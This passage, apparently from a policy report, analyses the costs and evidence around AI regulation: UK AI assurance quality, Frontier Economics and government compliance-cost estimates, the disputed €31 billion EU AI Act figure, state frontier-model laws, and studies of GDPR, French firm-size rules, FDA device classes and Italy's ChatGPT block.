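
Honest auditors can also rely on bad methods. For instance, a tool that compares only approval rates would pass a lender that approved Black and white applicants equally often but charged Black applicants more. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed "either mention, recommend, or incorporate" metrics that could result in harm. The government's roadmap later changed "more than 38%" to "as much as 38%". It also said that these tools "may utilise" such metrics, which is a stronger claim because a guide can mention a metric without using it.

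Both versions give a share of tools, regardless of how many people use each one, so neither means that 38% of audits are wrong. A problematic metric may also do no damage if the auditor uses better ones alongside it. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that assurance always provides information worth what it costs. The roadmap describes the quality of British assurance products and services as unclear. Certificates in AI assurance skills exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, issues one.

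### Britain's attempt to improve quality

The government considered three ways of making the quality of assurance easier to see: certifying individual assurers, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it decided that the market wasn't ready for the other two. Certifying a process such as a bias audit takes time and money that small firms may not have, and best practice changes quickly enough to leave a certificate out of date. Accrediting firms requires technical standards, and few exist yet.

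The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) reports that earlier research also favoured creating a profession, because it would give consumers and regulators confidence that assurers follow accepted standards. A profession could help with the information problem if the qualification is hard to get and members can lose it for bad work. It does less about the conflict of interest that arises when clients pay their own auditors. A qualified auditor who depends on one large client still has a reason to please that client, even under a voluntary code of ethics. Qualifications can also raise prices by limiting who may do the work, and assurance firms already struggle to recruit.

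DSIT promised the roadmap by the end of 2024 and published it in September 2025. The consortium meant to build the profession followed in June 2026, with an initial term of one year. BCS chairs it, and its members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the work for that year includes a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and requirements for the information that clients should give assurers. The information requirements could matter most for quality, because even a well-qualified auditor will miss some faults without seeing the training data.

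The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund pays for new methods of testing highly capable systems. Its first round was due to open in spring 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament that March, Narayan (2026) said the government was still establishing the fund. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed it as active in July but named no projects that had received money. An earlier competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. It ended in March 2025, and the teams' work has been public since then.

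Assurance may also get money from a larger source, the government's fund to support British AI. The government listed "trust, integrity and assurance" among five priorities for the fund in a House of Lords debate in June 2026, which Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* reproduces.

By December 2026, techUK said delivery of the roadmap was "well underway", and the National Physical Laboratory had opened a Centre for AI Measurement. techUK is helping to deliver the roadmap, so it isn't a neutral judge. The progress it describes consists of new bodies and work in progress, which is reasonable six months into the consortium's first year but isn't yet evidence of better audits or faster adoption.

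At £6.9 million per bank, the £11 million fund would cover its cost if its methods led just two banks to adopt good models two years early. The government would have to show that those banks would otherwise have waited, by recording their plans before they used the new methods. It could test the profession more directly by giving registered and unregistered assurers the same AI systems, some with planted faults, and counting the faults each group found and the sound systems it wrongly rejected.

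## Estimating what safety rules cost the firms that must follow them

A safety requirement costs a firm whatever it spends because of the rule and wouldn't have spent otherwise. Officials usually estimate this in four steps:

1. List the duties, such as keeping records or testing for accuracy.
2. Price each duty for one product, as hours of work times an hourly wage, plus fees and purchases.
3. Multiply by the number of products and firms that the rule covers.
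4. Subtract what the firms would have done anyway.

The second step takes up most of the pages in a typical assessment, but the large disagreements come from the third and fourth.

### A small supplier

Suppose a company sells two AI products, one that screens job applicants and one that scores loan applications, and both count as high-risk under rules like the first draft of the EU's AI Act. Frontier Economics priced this kind of case for the British government. It took the hours from a 2021 study for the European Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and applied British wages. For one product:

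| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time on training data, records, testing, human oversight and information for users | 343 hours at £30.35 | £10,409 |
| Extra staff | A fifth of a full-time job | £11,046 |
| Software and outside services | €5,500 | £4,890 |
| Work the firm already does | Half of the above | −£13,173 |
| Preparing for a conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the rules | 150 hours | £4,552 |
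| Certification fees | €18,200 | £16,182 |
| Total | | £33,906 |

Complying with the rules for two high-risk products costs a firm £67,812 a year. The average small AI firm in Frontier's data had revenue of about £1.8 million in 2020, so this is almost 4% of its revenue, or 38% of its profit at the 10% margin Frontier assumes. Frontier also assumes that firms pass half the cost on to customers and close if the other half exceeds their profit. A firm with two high-risk products would therefore need revenue of at least £339,060 to stay open.

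Three assumptions affect the estimate more than the hourly wage does. The certification fee is nearly half the total, but under the Act as adopted, most suppliers of high-risk systems can assess themselves. Without the fee, the company's bill falls to about £35,400. The deduction for existing work comes from the CEPS-led study, which assumed that IT firms had already done half of what the Act required because of earlier laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A company that had done none of it would pay about £94,200. Frontier also counts the full amount every year, although later years would cost much less if a certificate lasted several years.

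### Frontier's two scenarios

Frontier Economics completed the fullest British study of these costs in 2022, and the government published it in March 2023. The study compared two kinds of regulation with a baseline of no new British rules. In the first, a new central regulator enforces rules modelled on the EU's draft. These rules ban some systems, require high-risk ones to pass an assessment before sale, and make suppliers tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. In the second, existing regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority each write rules for their own sector. They ban fewer systems and class fewer as high-risk, but all other AI firms have to meet some minimum requirements.

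| Assumption or estimate | Central regulator | Existing regulators |
|---|---|---|
| AI firms banned | 3.25% | 1.62% |
| AI firms with high-risk systems | 8.08% | 4.02% |
| Yearly cost per high-risk product, small or medium-sized firm | £33,906 | £29,759 |
| Yearly cost per product under the lighter duties | £2,751, for 39% of firms | £2,884, for 94% of firms |
| Rise in consumer trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
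| Resulting rise in purchases of AI | 0.38% | 0.81% |
| Rise in an index of policy uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Extra regulatory staff, before growth in the market | 500 | 458 |

In the baseline, British AI firms' domestic revenue grows from £11.4 billion in 2023 to £24.4 billion in 2032. Assuming steady growth between those years and discounting by 3.5% a year, Frontier's assumptions imply roughly the following ten-year effects on that revenue:

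| Effect on AI firms' revenue | Central regulator | Existing regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Banned products | −£4.7 billion | −£2.3 billion |
| Compliance costs | −£0.15 billion | −£0.1 billion |
| Investor uncertainty | −£0.7 billion | −£0.4 billion |
| Consumer trust | +£0.6 billion | +£1.2 billion |

The compliance line is small partly because it measures lost sales rather than what firms spend on complying. Firms spend slightly more in total under the second scenario because the minimum requirements apply to almost every firm.

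### Why bans dominate

Frontier's main finding is that banning products reduces the value of the AI market far more than any other measure. This follows almost directly from its assumption that a ban removes firms with average revenue, while compliance costs drive out only the smallest. Frontier also assumed that a supplier couldn't redesign a banned product and that its customers wouldn't buy another one instead. In practice, a bank whose scoring tool was banned would probably buy a lawful one, and the revenue would move to another AI firm. If half the customers bought replacements from British suppliers, the loss would halve.

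The share of firms banned is a judgement by officials. They rated each sector's AI risk as high, medium or low, and assumed that a ban would remove 10%, 5% or 2% of its AI firms respectively. Most AI firms are in information and communication, which officials rated low-risk, so more than a third of the banned firms are in low-risk sectors and only about 6% are in high-risk ones. Assuming no bans in low-risk sectors would cut the ten-year loss from £4.7 billion to £2.9 billion. The second scenario's loss is half as large because Frontier assumed, based on interviews with businesses and experts, that sector regulators would ban half as many firms.

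Lost revenue also differs from lost welfare, since a ban is meant to remove products that harm people. In *AI regulation*, a short summary of the study, Frontier Economics qualifies the finding by saying that the effect on the market is significantly larger if a ban removes low-risk AI by mistake. The qualified version is more useful to someone drafting a ban because it separates the sales a regulator means to stop from those it doesn't.

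### How much trust could offset

People also quote the finding that higher consumer trust could offset much of the cost of regulation. On the figures above, it offsets about a tenth of the losses under a central regulator and about two-fifths under existing regulators.

Frontier Economics acknowledges that the evidence for either share is thin. After talking to experts, it assumed that transparency rules would raise trust by half a point among the people they reach, and that bans would raise it by a quarter of a point. It also assumed that assessments of high-risk systems would have no effect because few people would know about them. To estimate how trust affects sales, it used a study of online shopping based on a panel in Pakistan, in which a one-point improvement in perceived risk raised people's intention to buy by 11.7%.

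How they combined the gains in trust matters even more. They averaged the gains across all the rules in a scenario, including those with no effect, so adding an ineffective rule lowers the estimate. But the rules would apply together, and adding up the gains under the central regulator gives 0.49 points instead of 0.08. That would raise the benefit to more than £3 billion and offset over half of the losses. The gains probably overlap, so the true gain may lie between the two figures.

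The second scenario is also inconsistent. Its 0.81% rise in purchases corresponds to a 0.17-point gain in trust, but the published table gives a gain of 0.13 points, which would raise purchases by about 0.6%.

### Investors and regulators

Frontier Economics estimated the effect on investors using an index that counts news articles about policy uncertainty. The British index rose by 2.57 points in the month of the Brexit referendum and by 0.19 when the GDPR took effect. Frontier assumed that a central AI regulator would have the same effect as the GDPR and that sector rules would have half that effect, for two years in each case. It then applied a finding from Spanish firms, which implies about 6% less investment in small and medium-sized AI firms under the central regulator. Because the model bases these firms' revenue on the previous year's venture capital, their revenue also falls by about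 6%.

That result depends on a figure that needs correcting. The annex adds £800,000 of government funding for 2020 to private investment of £1.32 billion and describes this as multiplying the total by 1.8, but multiplying by 1.8 adds about £1.1 billion. If £800,000 were the right figure, the same fall would be about twice as large relative to total investment.

Frontier estimated regulators' budgets by multiplying staff numbers by £105,818 per person, based on the spending of nine existing regulators. It estimated that a central regulator would need 729 people in 2023, after allowing for market growth, and would cost £77 million a year, plus £39 million to set up. Spreading the work across 61 existing regulators would cost about £70 million a year, with no set-up cost.

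### The government's version of the same sums

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) draws on Frontier's work but ranks the costs very differently. It estimates that under EU-style rules, compliance would cost £6.66 billion over ten years, while the loss from bans and business closures would be only £484 million.

One reason is that the department counted lost profit instead of lost revenue. At a 10% margin, Frontier's £4.7 billion in lost revenue becomes £470 million in lost profit. Profit is the better measure of what owners lose, though it leaves out the loss to customers who valued a banned product at more than its price. The department also included companies that build AI for their own use. In its worked example for 2023, AI firms spend £49 million on compliance and these other companies spend £513 million.

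Most of the government's cost estimate therefore depends on how many ordinary businesses have built a system that the law covers. The department started with a forecast of 573,000 businesses using AI and a survey suggesting that 40% of adopters develop it in-house. It assumed that these in-house developers are as likely as AI firms to have high-risk systems, but with half the compliance cost per system. That implies about 18,600 businesses, most of them small, with high-risk AI they built themselves. If the law covered only a tenth of the in-house developers in the estimate, the estimated cost for 2023 would fall from £562 million to about £100 million.

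Frontier Economics had already found that this number was uncertain. It estimated in-house compliance costs in two ways, first by scaling up the costs of AI firms and then by using the survey to count businesses. With 2020 firm counts and Frontier's published unit costs, the first method gives about £10 million a year and the second about £600 million. Frontier warned that some businesses in the survey may have described something as AI that the law wouldn't.

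The cost per product differs much less. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology used £36,981 for a high-risk system, and adding 20% to Frontier's wage figure to cover other employment costs gives almost exactly the same amount. The department also estimated that a small firm would spend £197 on reading the law, with one employee taking three minutes for each of 108 pages. It called its reading costs a minimum because they leave out training and legal advice. Most companies would need legal advice, because they could be fined up to 6% of their global revenue.

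The government preferred a lighter option, in which existing regulators would have a duty to consider a set of principles. Its estimated compliance cost is £202 million, about a thirtieth of the cost of EU-style rules. The gap comes mainly from officials' assumptions that each business would face 10% of the EU-style cost and that far fewer businesses would act. Officials describe these estimates as uncertain and ask for better evidence, so the assessment doesn't establish how much cheaper the British approach would be.

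All three options in the assessment have a net cost, because the department put no money value on prevented harm. EU-style rules would have to prevent about £880 million of harm a year to break even. In its report, Frontier cites an estimate that workplace discrimination costs the British economy £127 billion, and supposes that AI causes 1% of this and that regulation prevents a tenth of AI's share. That would be worth £127 million a year, about a seventh of what is needed. The rest would have to come from preventing other harms, such as unsafe products or fraud.

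### The €31 billion dispute

The study led by CEPS also produced the best-known figure for the cost of the EU's AI Act. It estimated that a high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop would need about €29,000 of extra work, or 17% of the development cost. Its authors rejected the way others used this figure. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* The paper concluded that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

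CEPS researchers replied that September, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, that the Center had applied the 17% to AI spending generally, when it covered only high-risk systems, which their study put at about 10% of the total. The 17% was also a maximum, for companies not already doing any of the required work. Correcting the first mistake alone reduces €31 billion to €3.1 billion. If companies were already doing half the work, the figure would fall to about €1.6 billion.

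The two sides also disagreed about small firms. The Center warned that a business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. Most of this was the cost of setting up a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks products. CEPS had estimated this at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance, so the first year could cost up to about €401,000. A medical device company would already have such a system, but a start-up selling its first hiring tool might have to build one. Some firms could therefore pay €400,000, but this is mostly a first-year cost, and applying it to every firm would overstate the cost to the market.

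CEPS was right about the arithmetic, but its total depends on the assumption that 10% of systems are high-risk. If 30% were, the corrected figure would be €9.3 billion. Frontier Economics found no reasoning for the 10% figure in the study. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, also questioned it, and complained that the Commission's assessment neglected small firms and investment. Any cited total for the Act should come with the share of systems it covers and the amount of existing work it deducts.

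### When the rules change

The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Commission expected the whole package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package also covers data protection, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents, so this figure doesn't measure what the AI Act costs or what changing it would save.

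Delaying the rules by sixteen months would save the small supplier described earlier about £90,000, at £67,812 a year. A careful supplier would save less, because it would already have spent some of that money preparing for the first deadline. The delay would also mean sixteen more months without the protection the rules provide.

The estimated cost of a rule can depend heavily on which technology it covers, as California's rules on automated decisions show. They require businesses to notify people before using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, and in many cases to let them opt out. Staff at the state's privacy agency estimated that an early draft would cost businesses $834 million in the first year. After the agency narrowed the definition of the technology in 2025, the estimate fell to $143 million. The $3.5 billion figure that some opponents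 cited was the estimated first-year cost of a package that also included cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments.

### A frontier developer under three state laws

California's agencies must publish an economic assessment of any regulation they expect to have an impact of more than $50 million in a year. The legislature doesn't have to do this for a bill, and legislative fiscal notes usually estimate a law's cost to the state. The laws for frontier developers (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) all came from legislatures, so an estimator has to work out companies' costs from the duties those laws impose.

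Suppose a developer releases four major models a year and spends $400,000 a year, or $200 an hour, on each safety employee. The staffing figures below are illustrative. The audit fee is the low end of what Brundage and colleagues expect a deeper audit to cost.

| Duty | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and keep it up to date | Four people | $1.6 million |
| Publish a safety report for each model | 2,000 hours per model | $1.6 million |
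| Report serious incidents and handle staff concerns | Two people | $0.8 million |
| Independent audit, from 2028 | Fee | $1.0 million |
| Help the auditor | 2,000 hours | $0.4 million |
| Total | | $5.4 million |
| Work the developer would have done anyway | Three-quarters of the first two lines | −$2.4 million |
| Compliance cost | | $3.0 million |

The cost is 0.6% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in New York's law, compared with almost 4% for the small British supplier. Even with a $5 million audit, the developer's cost would be 1.4% of revenue.

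The deduction is the hardest part to defend. Large developers were publishing safety frameworks before these laws existed, but a company can drop a voluntary policy when competition gets tougher. If this developer would have stopped publishing without the law, the compliance cost is the full $5.4 million, and the law also changes its behaviour more than the deduction implies. A low compliance cost can mean that a law requires little that companies weren't already doing.

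Adding separate estimates for the three states would count much of the work more than once. California allows 15 days to report a serious incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a developer covered by both would probably build one process that meets the shorter deadline. Many of the businesses Frontier Economics interviewed said they would follow the strictest rules everywhere to avoid designing different systems for different countries.

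These sums cover paperwork, staff and audits. A rule that delayed a release could cost far more. If a new model would earn $50 million of profit a month until a better one replaced it, a one-month delay would cost $50 million, almost 17 times the $3.0 million in the table.

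## Testing whether regulation slows innovation and growth

Compliance costs don't include the effects of companies changing their plans because of a rule. The small supplier described earlier would pay £67,812 a year to keep selling two high-risk products. If it dropped one of them, its compliance cost would halve, but the economy would lose whatever that product added to output. A start-up that never opens because of the rule has no compliance cost. Compliance costs can also overstate the loss to the economy, if customers use more AI because they trust regulated suppliers.

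### What a credible test needs

To test a rule's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, usually from a comparison group. Suppose a country introduces an AI rule and the number of new AI firms there falls from 200 to 170 a year. In a similar country without the rule, it falls from 200 to 190. The rule probably reduced the number of new firms by 20 a year, since a drop of 10 would have happened anyway. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the rule, the number of new firms would have changed by the same amount in both countries, so researchers check whether the two countries had similar trends in earlier years.

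The method also fails if the rule affects the comparison group. If ten entrepreneurs respond by opening their firms across the border, one country loses ten firms and the other gains ten. The estimated loss is then 20 firms, although the two countries together have lost none.

A test also needs a clear date from which to measure the regulation's effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the EU adopted it in 2024, and its duties start in stages over several years. Companies may react at any of these points, and a researcher who tries every date is likely to find an apparent effect at one of them by chance.

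A test also has to measure an outcome that matters. Apps, patents and investment deals are easier to count than economic output, but a fall in any of them may not make people poorer. For example, the apps lost after a regulation may have had no users.

### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. About a third of all apps disappeared around that time, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

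Many of the missing apps would probably have been useful. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of their net benefit from apps (the benefit minus what they paid).

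The study's weakness is its comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store. The figures for six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, ranged from 37.7% to 50%, so an ordinary difference-in-differences test would find almost no effect. Janßen and colleagues argue that the law affected developers everywhere, so no unaffected group exists. But the figures would look the same if something other than the law had caused the apps to leave.

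Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google's own removal of apps, rather than the GDPR, caused the decline in its store. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it had also begun removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. On one day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared from Google's store. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, shrank only from 2.03 million to 1.96 million apps while Google's lost hundreds of thousands.

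Janßen and colleagues found that 29.7% of apps asking for sensitive permissions left the store within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. The GDPR could explain the difference, but so could Google's purge. Their evidence on new apps is stronger, because entry fell by about half on both Google's and Apple's stores. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Those shares may be too low, because the survey missed developers who had left the business. The survey shows that the law stopped some apps, though it probably didn't remove a third of those on sale.

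### Venture investment after the same law

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) found that weekly venture deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States after GDPR took effect, but its data covered only four months under the law. The published version, which INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises, extended the data to almost a year and found a 26.1% fall in monthly deals. The fall was larger, about 31%, for ventures that relied more on data, which makes the law a more likely cause than a general slump in European investment. The effect was strongest in the first six months.

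An American investor who avoids a Berlin start-up may fund one in Boston instead, and the comparison would count that move twice, as a European loss and an American gain. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), by some of the same economists, tracked investors as well as companies. It found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, while deals by EU investors showed no statistically significant fall. The lost American investment came to about $1.6 billion a year, or roughly 0.01% of the EU's GDP, and the effect weakened over time.

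A newer version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), improves the comparison by also comparing industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that don't, on both continents. A boom in American venture capital would affect both kinds of industry, so it is less likely to distort the result. The economists find a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds that involved American investors without European partners. Some of that fall is a change in how investors work together, because NBER reports that deals involving both American and European investors became more common. Two of the economists disclosed support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a technology policy organisation.

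Together, these papers are good evidence that a broad technology law can discourage foreign investment, especially in young companies. They don't measure what happened to output.

### French firms with 49 employees

French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A company with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, and so less reason to invent something that would make it grow.

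Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of innovative French firms drops sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. Companies that stay small might be less inventive anyway, so they also examined how firms responded when demand rose in their export markets. Most firms innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. Changes in foreign demand have little to do with how well a French company is run, so this test is more convincing than comparing firms by size.

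The researchers then put these results into a model of the whole economy. In the model, the duties act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7%:

1.7% × (1 − 0.057) = 1.6%

Annual growth therefore falls from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss of welfare is equivalent to at least 2.2% of consumption, about twice the estimate from earlier studies that ignored innovation. Aghion and colleagues inferred this slower growth from a model that assumes growth comes from firms' inventions. The regulation reduced only incremental patents, and they accept that this complicates their welfare estimate. If the most original inventions matter most for growth, the true loss is smaller.

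### A lower level of output or a lower growth rate

The French estimate is for the growth rate, while most claims about the cost of regulation concern the level of output. The table compares the two kinds of effect for an economy that starts at 100 and would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

| Years later | No rule | Output 1% lower from the first year | Growth of 1.9% instead of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
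| 1 | 102.0 | 101.0 | 101.9 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 120.7 | 120.7 |
| 25 | 164.1 | 162.4 | 160.1 |
| 50 | 269.2 | 266.5 | 256.3 |

The one-off fall looks much worse at first because it cuts first-year growth from 2% to about 1%. A study with only a year or two of data could therefore mistake it for a lasting slowdown. After about ten years, the lower growth rate does more economic harm.

A rule that only delays a technology lowers output temporarily. Suppose an AI technology will raise GDP by 10% in equal steps over ten years, and a rule delays each step by two months. Output is then about 0.17% lower in each of those years, and the gap closes once the technology has finished spreading. The total loss is about 1.7% of one year's GDP. A delay would reduce growth permanently only if it also slowed every later improvement, for example by leaving fewer companies doing research.

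### Medical devices under lighter rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers usually need clinical evidence before selling a Class III device, must usually show that a Class II device resembles one already on the market, and need only register most Class I devices. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved some types of device to a lower class. He compared them with similar devices that stayed in the same class, devices that moved later, and devices that treat related conditions.

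Moving device types from Class III to Class II increased patent filings and new device submissions by 140–315%. These types had averaged eight patents a year, so an increase of this size would bring them to between 19 and 33. The number of firms entering the market for the first time rose by 600%, though from a very low base of one firm per device type every ten years. Small and inexperienced companies responded most. Rogers cites a survey of mostly early-stage firms in which approval cost an average of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II one.

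Moving from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation. Patents rose by 62%, but in the comparison Rogers prefers, the increase could be due to chance. Prices of procedures using the devices fell by 32%, and hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61–71%. His explanation for the fall in hospitalisations is that manufacturers of Class II devices could defend themselves in court by pointing to their compliance with FDA rules. Once they lost that defence, they had more to fear from lawsuits and put more effort into safety. Safety improved most at large companies, which can't easily escape damages through bankruptcy. It didn't measurably change after a 2015 round of deregulation, when the manufacturers had no such defence to lose.

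The results for Class III, the strictest class, are less reassuring. Only 12 device types moved from Class III to Class II at the FDA's own initiative, and Rogers's preferred comparison suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalisations, although overall evidence on safety is inconclusive. The FDA also chose devices that it already considered suitable for lighter rules. Rogers estimates that moving a device type to a lower class no longer makes it less safe once the type is about 30 years old for Class III, or 63 for Class II. His study is therefore strong evidence for relaxing rules on old, well-understood products, but only weak evidence for doing so on new ones.

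Strict approval still reduces revenue for companies that introduce new kinds of products. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* describes research by the economist Ariel Stern, who found that the first device of its kind spends about 34% longer in approval than the next one. The extra wait costs the first company about 7% of the device's expected lifetime revenue. This makes small companies less likely to go first, though clear guidance from regulators can help.

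### Can rules prompt innovation?

Michael Porter, a business professor at Harvard, argued in the 1990s that well-designed regulation can make companies more innovative. A factory that has to cut its waste, for instance, might find a process that uses less raw material. The weak version of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, is that regulation leads companies to invent ways of complying. The strong version is that these inventions save companies more money than they spend on compliance.

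The weak version is easier to support. Apps asked for less private information after the GDPR, although Janßen and colleagues note that this partly continued an earlier trend. But companies may invent ways to comply by taking engineers off more valuable work. In a 1997 study that Jia and colleagues cite, Jaffe and Palmer found little evidence that an industry's patent applications were related to its compliance costs. Reviews of later research, mostly on environmental rules, have generally found more support for the weak version than the strong one.

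Pressure other than regulation can also lead to innovation in safety. The share of device types with at least one patent emphasising safety roughly doubled after devices moved to Class I, when manufacturers faced fewer rules but a greater risk of lawsuits. The Porter hypothesis therefore supports writing AI rules that leave developers free to find better methods, but it doesn't justify assuming that the resulting innovation will offset the cost of compliance.

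### How much these cases resemble AI safety rules

| Case | What resembles an AI safety requirement | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | It covers software sold across borders, and breaches can bring large fines | It restricts the data that many firms use to earn money, so it can cut revenue as well as raise costs |
| French labour duties | They start at a size threshold, as the state laws for frontier developers do | They concern employees and don't require anyone to test a product |
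| Medical device classes | Manufacturers need evidence before they can sell | The devices in the study are old, and approval can cost tens of millions of dollars |

The French case is a useful warning about thresholds, but frontier developers probably wouldn't respond the same way. For a developer at New York's revenue threshold, the illustrative compliance cost calculated earlier was only 0.6% of revenue, and a fast-growing AI company is unlikely to stop growing to save so little. A sharper threshold that imposed higher costs on small firms could have a stronger effect.

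The device evidence is most relevant to proposals that would make developers wait for approval. California's and New York's laws mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. The EU's high-risk duties fall in between, since a supplier must complete an assessment before sale but can usually do it without an outside assessor. Device manufacturers also faced established liability law, which could replace some of the FDA's checks. Courts have settled much less about who is liable when an AI system causes harm, so lighter AI rules may not improve safety in the same way.

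### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data used in training. The block started the next day and lasted about four weeks. Because its date was clear, researchers could compare programmers in Italy before and after the block, using programmers elsewhere in Europe as a comparison group.

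*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares hourly software releases by Italian users and a comparison group on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and share code. The two groups had followed very similar patterns in the days before the block. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after it began, then recovered as people found ways around it. *Beyond Code* (2025) finds that Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4% over the whole period and returned to its previous level once the block ended.

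These two results may be more consistent than they appear. A 50% fall on two of the 19 or so working days averages about 5% over the whole period, so the initial disruption could account for much of the 6.4% loss, though the papers measure output differently. Even if the 6.4% loss lasted the full four weeks, those programmers would lose only about 0.5% of a year's output.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) finds that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on similar technology, stayed available throughout, so the studies measure the effect of losing one product, not AI in general. Programmers also rely on AI much more now than they did in 2023, so losing today's tools could disrupt their work far more. Neither study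 shows how having to test a model before releasing it would affect a company.

### Products that reach Europe late

Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 and to EU users in July. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months later than in the United States. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (July 2026) reported on research linking data protection rules to slower launches of language models.

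These delays hurt Europeans who would have used the products, but AI safety rules didn't cause most of the delays. Bard's delay followed questions from Ireland's data protection regulator, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A company may also launch late because it hasn't finished translating a product, or because it wants to pressure regulators. To estimate the economic loss, a researcher would need to know how many people switched to a similar product in the meantime. When a rival chatbot is already available, the loss from a four-month wait could be close to zero.

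### Early evidence on the EU's AI Act

In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that compliance costs and possible fines could discourage American investment in AI and help China catch up. The available data don't yet show whether this will happen. Nagrath works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank affiliated with the Center for Data Innovation, which published the €31 billion estimate.

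The Polish article *AI Act już wpływa na decyzje inwestorów* ("The AI Act is already influencing investors' decisions") describes an appliedAI Institute survey of 113 European start-ups and 15 venture capital funds. Most of the investors expected the Act to make them less likely to fund companies with high-risk systems and to value those companies lower. They expected little change for low-risk systems, and some funds expected these to become slightly more attractive. The sample of funds is small, and the survey recorded what investors expected, not whether they withdrew money.

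*Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) reports that venture funding for European AI companies rose from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025. Funding therefore grew even as the first duties under the EU AI Act started to apply during 2025. But AI investment was booming around the world, so European funding might have risen even faster without the Act.

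A few large deals can also dominate such totals. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025. Most of that came from one investor in one country, and the share falls to 28% when the data include only EU members. The number of deals in EU countries alone would be a better measure for testing the Act's effects.

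*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined AI in healthcare over six years and found no sustained, statistically significant change in device approvals or patents after the EU announced the Act. Venture funding differed between EU and other countries, but only in a comparison of averages. This is weak evidence that announcing a rule does little harm. Medical devices already faced strict European rules, so the Act changed less for their makers than for a company selling hiring software. The study also couldn't measure the effect of duties that hadn't started.

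American companies are a poor comparison group for the EU AI Act because it can affect them too. In Thomson Reuters Foundation data on almost 3,000 companies, discussed in The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, nearly half of the companies that mention the Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. Comparing the number of start-ups in the EU and America before and after 2021 would also be misleading, because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a boom centred on American companies. That boom would make Europe look worse even if the Act had no effect.

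The Act's timetable could provide a better test. If its high-risk duties start on the dates the Commission proposed, they will cover hiring software eight months before they cover AI inside regulated products. Researchers could compare European companies in the two groups during those months. They should start collecting data well before then, because companies will prepare early.

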